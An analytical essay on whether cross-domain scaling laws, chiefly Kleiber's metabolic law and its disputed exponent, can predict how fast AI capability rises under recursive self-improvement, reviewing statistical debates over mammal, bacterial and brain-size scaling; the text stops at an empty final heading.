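# What cross-domain scaling laws can and cannot tell us about AI takeoff speed

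## The argument from scaling laws to AI takeoff speed

A scaling law is a regular relation between a system's size and another of its properties, such as how much energy an animal burns or how well an AI model predicts text. Several writers on AI have used scaling laws from other fields to forecast how quickly AI systems will improve once they do much of the research that improves them. Such an inference is a scaling analogy. Most people who use one expect it to show that progress will slow down, but the same biological facts have also been used to argue for very fast growth.

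### Power laws and their exponents

Most of the laws in question are power laws. A power law is a relation of the form

y = c·x^b

where x is usually size, and c and b are fixed numbers. If you multiply x by some factor, y grows by a fixed factor too, and it makes no difference where you started. The number b is the exponent. When b is 1, doubling x doubles y. When b is below 1, doubling x less than doubles y, and the relation is "sublinear". Above 1 it is "superlinear".

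The standard example is Kleiber's law. In the early 1930s, the physiologist Max Kleiber compared animals of very different sizes and found that basal metabolic rate (the energy an animal uses per unit of time at rest, fasting and at a comfortable temperature) rises roughly as the 3/4 power of body mass. A cat that weighs 100 times as much as a mouse therefore needs about 32 times the energy (100^(3/4) ≈ 32), so a gram of cat uses about a third as much energy as a gram of mouse. According to an essay from the University of Houston, a person burns about six times as much energy at rest as a tabby a tenth of the person's weight, and a cow ten times heavier than the person burns about six times as much as the person.

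Because of that constant sixfold step, a power law looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = b·log x + log c, the equation of a line with slope b. Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2017) present Kleiber's law in this form, with a slope of 3/4. If the points bend on such a plot, no single exponent describes them. Biologists still dispute whether 3/4 is the right exponent for animals, or whether any single exponent fits.

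Power laws are not inherently more likely to have exponents below 1. For example, a star with twice the Sun's mass shines about ten times as brightly, which implies an exponent above 3.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed

The AI half of the argument goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which the philosopher Toby Ord reprints in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

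"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premises leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. They establish only that a machine can build a better one, and perhaps that a whole series of such machines can follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the second 150 and the third 175, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good imagined, but none reaches 200. An explosion needs a further premise about the size and timing of the improvements, which people hope to support or refute with scaling laws.

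Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Ord uses the term broadly to cover full automation, cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and loops that soon stop producing gains. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the research on AI.

Speed matters because people need time to test each new system, fix its flaws and respond to its effects. Ord adds that if every release is a large jump over the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

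### How high, how fast, and whether it speeds up

There are three questions here: how high capability can go before something stops it, how fast it rises on the way, and whether the rise speeds up or slows down. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, separates how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get there. Ord goes further and treats limits on the level of capability, limits on its growth rate, and acceleration as separate things with different causes.

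Returns can diminish forever without output ever reaching a ceiling. If output rises as the 3/4 power of input, ten thousand times the input yields a thousand times the output, and a further ten thousandfold increase yields another thousandfold. Ord makes the same observation about the economic models that many forecasters use for AI research. These models describe diminishing returns with a power law, so diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in them, and any ceiling has to come from something else. Growth can just as easily accelerate most of the way to a low ceiling.

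Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Ord asks us to imagine that AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The curve of progress keeps its old shape, but a decade's worth of advances now arrives every year. Even conclusive proof that AI progress will not accelerate beyond that point would offer no reassurance about the first year.

One course that Ord finds plausible has three stages. At first, AI shortens the generation time, the time needed to get from one system to its successor, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time cannot get any shorter, growth continues at a high but steady percentage rate. Later, capability levels off. Evidence that capability levels off would be of little use for judging how rapid the earlier growth was.

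Acceleration in AI is also hard to assess because intelligence has no settled unit. Scaling laws for animals avoid this problem by using kilograms and watts. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The claim that returns to AI research are diminishing is therefore neither true nor false until a scale is specified.

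### Four arguments that people run together

The loosest version of the scaling analogy starts from how common diminishing returns are. Séb Krier, a writer on AI policy, comes close to it in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, where he suggests that returns may diminish within any given paradigm of AI research "since this can be observed nearly everywhere". But he allows that self-improving systems might avoid this by finding new paradigms, and he expects some version of that in the coming decade. Steve Newman is blunter in the subtitle of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, where he warns that improvements will become harder to find as AI learns to improve itself.

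For scaling laws in other domains to show that AI takeoff will be slow, their diminishing returns must be returns in the relevant sense, and they must diminish steeply enough. Kleiber's law does poorly on the first condition. The Santa Fe Institute slides label its slope "Diminishing Returns", which treats body mass as the input and energy use as the output, but animals do not grow bodies in order to burn food. If energy is the input, the same data give increasing returns, because mass rises as the 4/3 power of energy and 32 times the food sustains 100 times the body mass.

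Steepness is the harder problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists as one condition for an explosion that AI's self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both sides can accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about which of the two rates is larger. A survey of other fields where progress also gets harder measures neither rate.

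A bolder version of the argument carries over the exponent itself from other domains. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson do this explicitly in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note on robot factories that build more robot factories. They had no trustworthy data on how much production must grow before the cost of robots halves, so they looked at other sectors. Costs halve after about three doublings of production in the aggregate economy, between one and ten in chemicals, and only a fifth of a doubling for Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips. Each figure is equivalent to a power-law exponent, which is −1/3 for the aggregate economy and −5 for Moore's law. Hadshar and Davidson settle on a range of one to five doublings before the growth rate of the robot population doubles. This approach is reasonable without better data, but the figures for the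 other sectors differ by up to a factor of fifty.

An exponent from one domain applies to another only if the same cause produces it in both. *City Travel Scaling*, by the economist Robin Hanson, shows how this can fail. The physicist Geoffrey West has explained Kleiber's exponent by the constraints on the vessels that carry blood around a body. Hanson points out that engineers already know how to pipe air and water through a city with an overhead that grows only as the logarithm of the city's size. If blood vessels limit large animals, then evolution never produced the better design, and a system that people (or AIs) design need not have the same limit. Anyone who applies Kleiber's exponent to AI research must also say what corresponds to body mass and what corresponds to metabolic rate. The number of researchers, the amount of computing hardware and model size are all candidates, and there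 is no reason to expect them to give the same forecast.

Another argument is that growth eventually hits a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow growth long before it reaches a singularity, the point at which a model's growing quantity would become infinite. The result is an S-shaped curve. This is a strong reason to think some ceiling exists, but a forecast of slow takeoff needs a *low* ceiling, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the frictions will set in for automated AI research. Knowing that bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of space in a dish doesn't help us estimate the limit for AI.

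*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI will level off at roughly human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", because growth in processing power made modern AI possible and Moore's law is running out. This is better than an analogy, but the evidence is weak. In the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, better hardware has multiplied the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5 a year, while growing investment has contributed a factor of about 2.5 and more efficient algorithms a factor of about 3. Without any hardware gains, the other two would still multiply effective computing power by 7.5 a year, as long as spending keeps growing. Hardware isn't obviously near its limit either. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the energy efficiency of conventional computing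 could still improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million.

The last argument is that each generation of AI may take longer than the one before as the systems get larger, just as elephants breed more slowly than mice, and mice more slowly than bacteria. Hadshar and Davidson use the same pattern to argue for faster growth. Because small organisms replicate faster than large ones, they expect an incentive to build smaller and smaller machines. Based on fruit flies and rats, they conclude that the stock of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

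This pattern would imply a slowdown only if AI systems grew as they improved and the time between generations increased with system size. I see no general reason to assume either.

Algorithmic progress lowers the amount of computing that a given level of performance requires, so a better system can also be smaller. Forethought points out that once a developer has trained a powerful model, the developer can run millions of copies at once, with nothing comparable to a gestation period. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, compares artificial replicators with organisms of the same mass. Freitas and Merkle found that a simple replicator made of LEGO copied itself anomalously fast, and they concluded that even for physical machines, replication time depends on complexity as well as mass.

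Some systems also speed up as they grow. On the podcast The Great Simplification, West says that superlinear scaling in human societies quickens the pace of life, so that people have to do things "faster and faster" until the system suffers a "socioeconomic heart attack". Anyone who argues that AI research will slow down as it grows therefore has to explain why it should scale more like a mammal than a city.

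## Field measurements: fitting the metabolic scaling law

Anyone who wants to apply Kleiber's exponent to AI research first needs to know its value. Physiologists have worked on this since the nineteenth century, mostly with mammals, and the traditional candidates are 2/3 and 3/4. An elephant weighs more than a million times as much as a shrew, and over a millionfold range of mass, an exponent of 3/4 predicts an increase in energy use about three times as large as an exponent of 2/3 does.

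### From surface area to three-quarters

The case for an exponent of 2/3 starts from geometry. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so surface area rises as the 2/3 power of volume. A resting mammal loses heat mainly through its surface, and it has to produce heat as fast as it loses it. In 1883 the physiologist Max Rubner found that large and small dogs at rest used about the same energy per unit of surface area, and he proposed that metabolic rate is proportional to surface area, which would make the exponent 2/3.

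Kleiber's 1932 paper used 13 data points, from animals weighing between 150 grams and 679 kilograms. Kleiber settled on an exponent of 3/4, while Samuel Brody, making similar measurements independently, got 0.73. Both men had expected Rubner's 2/3 and were surprised, according to *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004). A 2020 review, *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, describes 3/4 as a rounded summary of the data that was easy to use on a slide rule, and nobody at first took it for a law of nature.

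Later compilations also came out near 3/4, but they were less independent than they seemed. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz examined the original sources in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001). Brody's influential 1945 list has 67 mammals, but 32 of the points are artificial, most of them calculated from equations fitted to earlier data. In 1960 Axel Hemmingsen published a graph of 15 mammals, largely from Brody's work. He drew a line with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had already established that value, and did not calculate the best fit. By 1984 a leading textbook called it "overwhelmingly certain" that the exponent was not 0.67.

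### The return of two-thirds

In a 1982 paper, the physiologist A. A. Heusner asked whether Kleiber's exponent of 0.75 was a statistical artifact. Heusner thought the true value was 2/3.

Such an artifact could arise if the individuals within each species follow a line with a slope of 2/3, but the lines for heavier species are higher, by 47% for every hundredfold increase in mass. A single line through the species averages would then have a slope of 3/4, even though the slope within each species is 2/3.

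Two replies defended the 3/4 exponent, and the argument died down until the late 1990s, when West and others published an explanation of it based on blood vessels.

Dodds and colleagues treated an exponent of 2/3 as the null hypothesis, the value to keep unless the measurements rule it out. They split the classic data sets at a body mass of 10 kilograms and fitted a separate line to each part. The largest set, which Heusner published in 1991, covered 391 mammal species.

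| Data set | Below 10 kg | Above 10 kg | All masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber (13 species) | 0.667 | 0.754 | 0.738 |
| Brody (35 real data points) | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Heusner (391 species) | 0.668 | 0.877 | 0.710 |

The slope is steeper for large mammals in all three sets, including Kleiber's own. For Heusner's full collection, the test of the slope rejected both 2/3 and 3/4, and Dodds and colleagues concluded that no single exponent explains the mammal data. They were cautious about the large mammals. Only 34 of Heusner's species weigh more than 10 kilograms, and they admit that this dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. A second test on the full collection checked whether the errors left by a given exponent still varied with body mass. It rejected 3/4 but not 2/3. Because this test used the rank order of the species, the few large mammals probably had little influence on it.

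White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, assembled data on 619 species. They dropped whole groups of mammals whose measurements might not meet the definition of basal metabolic rate, and they adjusted the rest to a common body temperature. After both steps, the slope was about 0.67.

### What each choice does to the slope

Savage and colleagues replied to these two studies in a 2004 paper. They merged the existing compilations into a list of 626 species and found that two compilations sometimes gave values that differed by a factor of ten for the same species, measured in the same original study. The causes included misplaced decimal points, faulty unit conversions and a column of bat data that was misaligned with the species names.

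A line fitted to all 626 species has a slope of 0.712, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.699 to 0.724, which excludes both traditional values, 2/3 and 3/4. But 477 of the species weigh less than a kilogram, so small mammals dominate the fit. Savage and colleagues therefore sorted the species by mass into 52 bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, averaged the species in each bin, and fitted a line to the averages. The slope rose to 0.737, with an interval of 0.711 to 0.762, which includes 3/4 but not 2/3.

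Binning gives an elephant alone in its bin as much weight as many rodents together in another. Savage and colleagues regard this as removing a bias, but there is only a bias to remove if the relation bends. If the points scatter around a straight line, the weighting doesn't change the fitted slope on average. The shift from 0.712 to 0.737 is too small to settle whether the relation bends, since the intervals overlap, but it is in the same direction as the table above. Savage and colleagues themselves expected a slight bend among the smallest mammals.

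The choice of species is harder to defend on either side, because researchers must trade clean measurements against a wide range of body sizes, and the two give different slopes. White and Seymour left out shrews, rabbits and hares, kangaroos, and the group that includes cattle, deer and antelope. There is good reason to worry about cattle, because a ruminant may need a week without food before it stops digesting, and researchers typically fast large herbivores for three days at most. Digestion raises the metabolic rate of large animals by a bigger factor than that of small ones, so including cattle that are still digesting makes the fitted line steeper. Including active animals would also make it steeper. In Savage and colleagues' binned data, the slope for mammals during maximum exercise is 0.828. But the exclusions also removed most of the smallest and largest mammals. Savage and colleagues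 point out that this cut the range of body mass from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5.

Body temperature matters less. Larger mammals run slightly warmer, and warmth speeds up metabolism, so temperature explains part of the apparent effect of size. Savage and colleagues calculate that correcting for temperature lowers the slope by 0.02, about a quarter of the distance from 3/4 to 2/3.

Shared ancestry can also distort the fit. Closely related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so a hundred species of mice are not a hundred independent tests of a law. Perching birds and other birds, for example, each have a slope of about 0.72, but a single line through all of them has a slope of about 0.67. Perching birds are mostly small and burn more energy for their size, which raises the left-hand end of the line and flattens it. Pooling the groups therefore lowers the slope,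 whereas in Heusner's artifact pooling raises it.

White and Seymour accounted for shared ancestry by averaging species into genera, genera into families and families into orders. Savage and colleagues object that this left only 17 points, spanning 2.5 orders of magnitude in mass, and that shrinking the range lowers the fitted slope. More recent methods keep every species and use the evolutionary tree to estimate how similar any two should be by descent. By 2009 analysts using such methods were rejecting both traditional values. Sieg and colleagues (2009) noted that reanalyses of mammal metabolism were multiplying while the publication of new measurements had fallen to levels last seen before 1960, so much of the dispute has been about how to analyse the same data.

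### Converting logarithms back

All of these slopes come from fitting straight lines to logarithms, a method that the biologist Gary Packard has argued for years can mislead. A least-squares fit minimizes the sum of the squared errors, and taking logarithms changes how much each error counts. Suppose a line predicts 0.2 watts for one mammal and 2,000 watts for another, and each actually uses 20% more. The two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale, but in watts the second is 10,000 times as large, and its square is 100 million times as large. A line that fits the logarithms well can therefore miss the largest animals' metabolic rates by hundreds of watts.

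Packard and a colleague compared two ways of fitting the law to the 52 binned averages from 2004. A line fitted to the logarithms gave an exponent of 0.737 but badly underestimated the elephant's metabolic rate. A power law fitted directly to the watts gave 0.909. The elephant was almost ten times as heavy as the next animal and almost entirely determined the direct fit, so they removed it. The direct fit then gave 0.686, a change of almost three times the gap between 2/3 and 3/4, while the logarithmic fit gave 0.728.

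Kerkhoff and Enquist (2009), in *Multiplicative by nature*, wrote a defence of logarithms in response to Packard. The argument is that biological variation is proportional. Two mice of equal mass might differ by 20% in metabolic rate, and so might two elephants, but nobody expects two mice to differ by 400 watts. *An extended multiplicative error model of allometry* (2024) writes out the model that this implies:

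y = c·x^b·e^ε

Here ε is a normally distributed random number with a mean of zero. Because e^ε multiplies the prediction, the scatter in y grows with y. On logarithmic axes the scatter has the same width everywhere, as an ordinary least-squares line assumes. *Assessment of a Takagi–Sugeno-Kang fuzzy model assembly* (2020) summarizes the biological argument for this model, which is that growth, reproduction and metabolism are all essentially multiplicative processes.

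The defenders of logarithms have the stronger case on the exponent. In Packard's own direct fit, the scatter in watts increased with body mass, as multiplicative error implies. Converting a logarithmic line back to watts does introduce a bias, because the line then gives a typical value somewhat below the average. But the standard correction multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so it changes c but not the exponent b. That factor is about 1.06 with the scatter that Dodds and colleagues found among mammals below 10 kilograms.

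The two camps have also moved closer together. *Evaluating model fit to determine if logarithmic transformations are necessary in allometry* (2013) proposed using model fit to decide, case by case, whether to log-transform the data. Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, still wants to abandon logarithms, but recommends fitting several models with different assumptions about random error, which can include multiplicative error, and choosing among them.

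Packard found a more awkward problem for the 3/4 law in the 2004 data. Even on logarithmic axes, the errors around the straight line formed a parabola, with the line too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

### A curve in place of a line

Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues, in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010), gave up the straight line. Van Savage, the first author of the 2004 defence of 3/4, was one of them. They used a recent compilation of 637 mammal species that admits only measurements made under basal conditions. They left out the orca, in case one enormous animal steered the result, and fitted the remaining 636 species with an extra term:

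log10 B = −1.5078 + 0.5400·log10 M + 0.0322·(log10 M)²

B is basal metabolic rate in watts and M is body mass in grams. If metabolic rate followed a power law, the coefficient of the squared term would be zero. The estimated coefficient is six times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance if the true value were zero (P ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰).

The slope of the curve at a given mass is called the local exponent. To find it, call the two coefficients b1 and b2 and differentiate with respect to log10 M:

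local exponent = b1 + 2·b2·log10 M = 0.5400 + 0.0644·log10 M

For a 10-gram mammal, log10 M is 1 and the local exponent is 0.60. For a 100-kilogram (100,000-gram) mammal, log10 M is 5 and the local exponent is 0.86. Doubling the mass therefore raises energy use by about 52% near 10 grams and about 82% near 100 kilograms.

The coefficient 0.5400 has no special meaning. It is the slope at a mass of one gram, where the logarithm is zero, and no adult mammal is that light. With mass in kilograms, the coefficient would be 0.733. MacKay pointed out this dependence on units and also objected that nothing in physics or physiology suggests a quadratic. Deeds, Savage and Fontana (2011), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling: A reply to MacKay*, answered that the coefficient of the squared term is the same in any unit, and that they had meant the quadratic only as a description of the data, with no claim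 about the cause.

Kolokotrones and colleagues found the bend in every check they tried. When they added body temperature to the model, which they had for 447 of the species, the local exponent ran from 0.57 to 0.87 over the range of the data. The squared term remained significant when they corrected for shared ancestry and when they accounted for habitat, climate and diet. Two other data sets, including the 2004 compilation, gave essentially the same results. The curve also gives good predictions for the orca and the Asian elephant, neither of which was in the fit. Using a curve therefore resolves much of Packard's complaint about the elephant without giving up logarithms, because the main fault was in fitting a straight line.

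The curvature also explains why careful researchers got different exponents. The local exponent rises from 2/3 at a body mass of about 93 grams to 3/4 at about 1.8 kilograms. A straight line fitted to curved data has roughly the curve's slope at the average logarithm of mass, so a data set with many mice will give an exponent near 2/3, and one with more large mammals will give an exponent near 3/4. Kolokotrones and colleagues tested this on eight earlier data sets and could predict the straight-line exponent for each from its distribution of body masses alone. Binning raised the slope in 2004 because it gave large animals more influence on the fit.

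Others had seen the bend before. Using data on about 85 mammals, Heinz Bartels reported in 1982 that the slope was 0.42 below 260 grams and 0.76 above. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, found that the slope rose with mass in two collections, of 391 and 619 species. *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism* (2014) later combined three compilations into a dataset of 746 species and found the curve again, with and without corrections for temperature and ancestry. It also found similar bends in other traits that should depend on metabolism, such as life span and the rate at which mammals produce offspring, but not in population density.

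The upper end of the curve is less certain because researchers have measured basal metabolism in so few large mammals. A quadratic keeps getting steeper as mass increases, and Kolokotrones and colleagues warn that this steepening may only reflect the shortage of data. They do extrapolate the curve to suggest a largest possible mammal, but a curve chosen for its fit to smaller mammals is weak evidence for such a limit.

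### Reanalyses since 2023

Recent studies have not restored agreement on a single exponent. *What is complex allometry?* (2023), another of Packard's papers, warns that taking logarithms can produce a bend. In data on Madagascan cockroaches, a squared term was significant on logarithmic axes, yet an ordinary power law described the untransformed measurements well enough. This is a good reason for caution about small bends in small data sets, but it is less of a concern for the mammal curve, which predicts metabolic rates for animals not included in the fit. A fit to untransformed data also gives little weight to the smallest animals, so it is poorly suited to detecting a bend among them.

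*Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate* (2025) bears on Heusner's old suspicion that the slope within species differs from the slope between them. It covers 174 species of fish, amphibians, reptiles, insects and other invertebrates. The average slope within a species was 0.760, and the slope across species, corrected for shared ancestry, was 0.768. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so comparing species doesn't produce a steeper slope in these animals. The study didn't include mammals, so it can't settle whether Heusner was right.

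A result from April 2026 appears to favour the other side. *A Neuro-Symbolic Bioinformatics Framework for Unlocking Chordate Physiological Dark Data* used software to extract 516 metabolic records for reptiles, birds and mammals from the literature, and a line fitted to them has a slope of 0.656. The paper presents this only as a check that the extracted numbers are plausible. It shouldn't count for more, because reptiles use far less energy than mammals of the same size, so the slope of a pooled line depends on which sizes of reptile are in the sample. The line also accounts for only about half of the variation. *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits* (2026), a study of fossil molluscs that needed an exponent for its calculations, describes the 3/4 law as an active area of research with no clear consensus.

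### How much a high R² proves

Such a clear bend escaped general notice for so long partly because people judge a fit by R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line or curve accounts for. In the 2010 data, the straight line has an R² of 95.8% and the curve raises it only to 96.1%, so the squared term hardly seems worth including if R² is the only test.

R² is high here mainly because mammals vary so much in size. Among mammals under 10 kilograms, a typical species' energy use differs from the best-fit line by a factor of about 1.4. That is a large error for predicting a single species, but it is tiny compared with the difference in energy use between a shrew and a moose. Any line with about the right slope will therefore account for most of the variation.

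Suppose every mammal sat exactly on the 2010 curve, as given by its published coefficients, and the species were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 grams to a tonne. The local exponent would rise from 0.57 to 0.93 across that range, yet a straight line through these points would still have an R² of 99.6%. A high R² over many orders of magnitude therefore does not establish that a relation is a power law or determine the exponent even roughly. A plot of the errors against size is much more informative, because a bend shows up as a pattern.

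The same applies to any law fitted to data on logarithmic axes, whether the horizontal axis shows body mass or the computing power used to train an AI model. A slightly wrong exponent causes little error within the range of the data, but the error grows the further the law is extrapolated. Suppose a physiologist had measured only mammals of around 10 grams, found a local exponent of 0.60, and used it to predict the metabolic rate of a 100-kilogram mammal. The prediction would be about 30 watts, whereas the 2010 curve gives about 99.

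## Comparisons across groups: how much the exponent varies

Other animals mostly don't follow the mammal curve, which suggests it doesn't describe something general. The exponent for metabolic rate differs between groups of species, and within one species it can change as an animal grows, exercises or warms up.

### Between species and within them

The slope of the 2010 mammal curve rises with body mass, so the curve already predicts some differences between orders of small and large mammals. Glazier (2005), in *Beyond the ‘3/4-power law’*, fitted separate lines to several orders, so this prediction can be checked.

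| Order | Median mass | Exponent expected from the 2010 curve | Exponent Glazier found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 69 g | 0.66 | 0.669 ± 0.026 |
| Bats | 76 g | 0.66 | 0.781 ± 0.056 |
| Carnivorous marsupials | 100 g | 0.67 | 0.752 ± 0.031 |
| Shrews, hedgehogs and relatives | 22 g | 0.63 | 0.457 ± 0.080 |

The curve fits rodents but not the other three groups. Bats and rodents have nearly the same median mass, yet their exponents differ by more than the gap between 2/3 and 3/4. Glazier did not correct the lines for shared ancestry, but that seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

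Cold-blooded vertebrates tend to have higher exponents. Glazier found exponents above 0.8 for frogs, for salamanders, and for lizards and snakes. The figure for lizards and snakes excludes boas, which use unusually little energy for their size. With boas included, it is 0.70. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* also reports exponents above 3/4 for fish, amphibians and reptiles.

The spread is wider still within species. Glazier collected 642 exponents for 218 animal species, and about half differed significantly from 3/4. The exponent differed significantly from 3/4 in 71% of the studies with at least 50 measurements, and in 73% of those in which the largest animal weighed at least 100 times as much as the smallest. These figures count against the explanation defenders of the law had given for such results, which was that the samples were small and the ranges of body size narrow.

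These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a large sample can reject 3/4 when the true exponent is 0.77, a difference too small to matter for a forecast. The sizes of the differences are more informative. In a separate collection of 413 invertebrate species, Glazier found a mean exponent of 0.95 for open-water animals, such as jellyfish and krill, and 0.74 for the rest. If an open-water animal doubles in mass, its energy use rises by about 93%, compared with 67% for the others.

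The exponent also varies with age. It is 1.11 in young cotton rats and 0.48 in adults, so doubling body mass more than doubles a juvenile's energy use but raises an adult's by about 40%. In rainbow trout, the exponent falls from 0.97 in larvae and young juveniles to 0.79 later in life.

Exercise raises the exponent to about 0.88 in birds and mammals, an increase that Savage and colleagues also found. The exponent is also above the resting value in hibernating mammals, at 0.83 in Glazier's calculation from 42 species. Temperature affects it too. Across more than 200 crustacean species, the exponent was 0.73 at 20°C and 0.63 at 29°C.

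Some of this variation is surely noise. Studies of the laboratory rat alone have produced exponents from 0.35 to 0.97. Adult rats don't vary much in size, so small errors can change the fitted slope a lot. But noise doesn't explain why open-water animals differ so consistently from the rest. Glazier attributes the variation to several physical limits combined with adaptation to different ways of life.

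### Bacteria, protists and animals

The largest departure from 3/4 comes from bacteria. In 2010 John DeLong, Jordan Okie and colleagues compared prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus), protists (single cells with a nucleus) and small aquatic animals. The organisms spanned about 16 orders of magnitude in mass, and all lived on organic food. The researchers adjusted the measurements to a common temperature and analysed fed and unfed organisms separately. Their paper is also a chapter of Okie's 2011 dissertation, *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions*.

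The exponent was between 1.7 and 2.0 for prokaryotes, 1.0 to 1.1 for protists and 0.76 to 0.79 for animals. Doubling body mass therefore multiplies energy use by between three and four in bacteria and by about 1.7 in animals.

DeLong and colleagues suggest that the exponent changed because the design of organisms changed. Larger bacteria have more genes, so they can make more kinds of enzyme and get more energy out of their food. But a bacterium produces its usable energy at its outer membrane, and as the cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area. Protists avoid this limit by producing energy in mitochondria, internal structures whose number can increase in proportion to the cell's volume. Eventually a single cell becomes too large to supply its mitochondria through its surface. Animals avoid that problem by having many small cells, but they need a network of vessels to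 supply those cells, and the network has its own limits.

DeLong and colleagues offer this as a set of hypotheses. They found that the number of genes in bacteria rises with cell size, roughly as the 0.35 power of mass. This fits the first step but doesn't show that the extra genes cause the extra energy use.

A serious weakness of the bacterial data is that researchers usually measure respiration per gram of culture without measuring the cells at the same time, as Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020) explain in *Life's Energy and Information*. Anastassia Makarieva led the compilation that supplied these data, and her team had to take cell sizes from other publications, even though bacteria change size depending on how well fed they are. She and her colleagues object that DeLong's analysis ignored this uncertainty, and they conclude that the difference between the three groups is not statistically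 significant.

I think the line-fitting method makes the problem worse. DeLong and colleagues used reduced major axis regression, which divides the ordinary least-squares slope by the correlation coefficient, so more scatter gives a steeper line. Suppose a bacterium's energy use per gram were unrelated to its size, so that the true exponent was 1. If energy use per gram varied as much between species as cell mass does, on logarithmic scales, this method would give an exponent of √2, or about 1.4. For it to give 1.7 or 2.0, energy use per gram would have to vary 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as cell mass. The method could therefore exaggerate the bacterial exponent substantially, but the data would have to be very scattered for it to produce the whole excess over 1.

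Later papers sometimes repeat the exponents without testing them. Kempes (2011), for example, gives a range from 1.96 for prokaryotes to 0.79 for animals, but takes it from earlier work.

Growth rates are better evidence, because they don't depend on measurements of respiration. In DeLong's data, the maximum growth rate of a population rises with body mass among prokaryotes and falls with it among protists and animals. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, found the same reversal between bacteria and organisms with nuclei in data from nearly 1,000 species, at least among those that live on organic food. They doubt that physical limits explain the decline, which is weaker than any of the proposed models predicts. They suggest instead that slightly harmful mutations build up as organisms get larger. The scaling may therefore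 have changed as DeLong claims, but for a different reason.

The evidence for a change between protists and animals looks weaker. If a protist's energy use were proportional to its mass, energy use per gram would be the same at every size, and growth rates should be about the same too. In DeLong's data, protist growth rates fall as the −0.26 power of mass, almost the same as in animals (−0.23). The mismatch between energy use and growth rates was not statistically significant, but Makarieva and colleagues also cite a newer analysis in which energy use per gram declines with size in protists much as it does in larger organisms. I put a fair amount of weight on bacteria being different and very little on there being three distinct exponents.

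### Brain size and neuron number

Brain size has a similar history. For about a century, biologists described brain mass in mammals as a power law of body mass and argued over whether the exponent was 2/3 or 3/4. When they fitted separate lines to different mammalian orders, they got different exponents and looked for a biological explanation for each.

Venditti, Baker and Barton's *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024) showed that much of this variety came from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. Across 1,504 species, orders with larger bodies had shallower slopes. A single curve for all mammals fitted much better than a separate line for each order, and the curvature did not differ significantly between orders. Per unit of body mass, brain size changes about 44% less in the largest mammals than in the smallest.

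As mammals get larger, the exponent for brain size falls while the one for metabolic rate rises, so the two curves bend in opposite directions. The bend in brain size remained when Venditti and colleagues accounted for metabolic rate in the 572 species for which they had both measurements. Knowing how one of these traits scales with body size therefore wouldn't tell you even which way the other curve bends in the same animals.

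The brain curve extends well beyond mammals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, fitted a curve to 4,679 species, including birds, reptiles, fish and insects. Allowing each major class its own curve did not improve the fit, and only 5 of 51 smaller groups departed clearly from the common curvature. The bend is slight, but it matters at extreme body sizes. For a sperm whale, whose brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, a straight line predicts about 12 kilograms and the curve predicts about 7.

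This is a reason not to treat every new exponent as a new law. A single curve can sometimes replace a collection of lines, as it does here, but it did not do so for the metabolic rates of bats and shrews.

Even a good scaling law for brain mass may describe the wrong quantity if you care about what brains can do. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei. She found that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. A macaque's brain is slightly heavier than a capybara's but has about four times as many neurons. Brain mass is therefore a poor guide to the number of neurons unless you also know which group the animal belongs to.

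### What an average near 3/4 can predict

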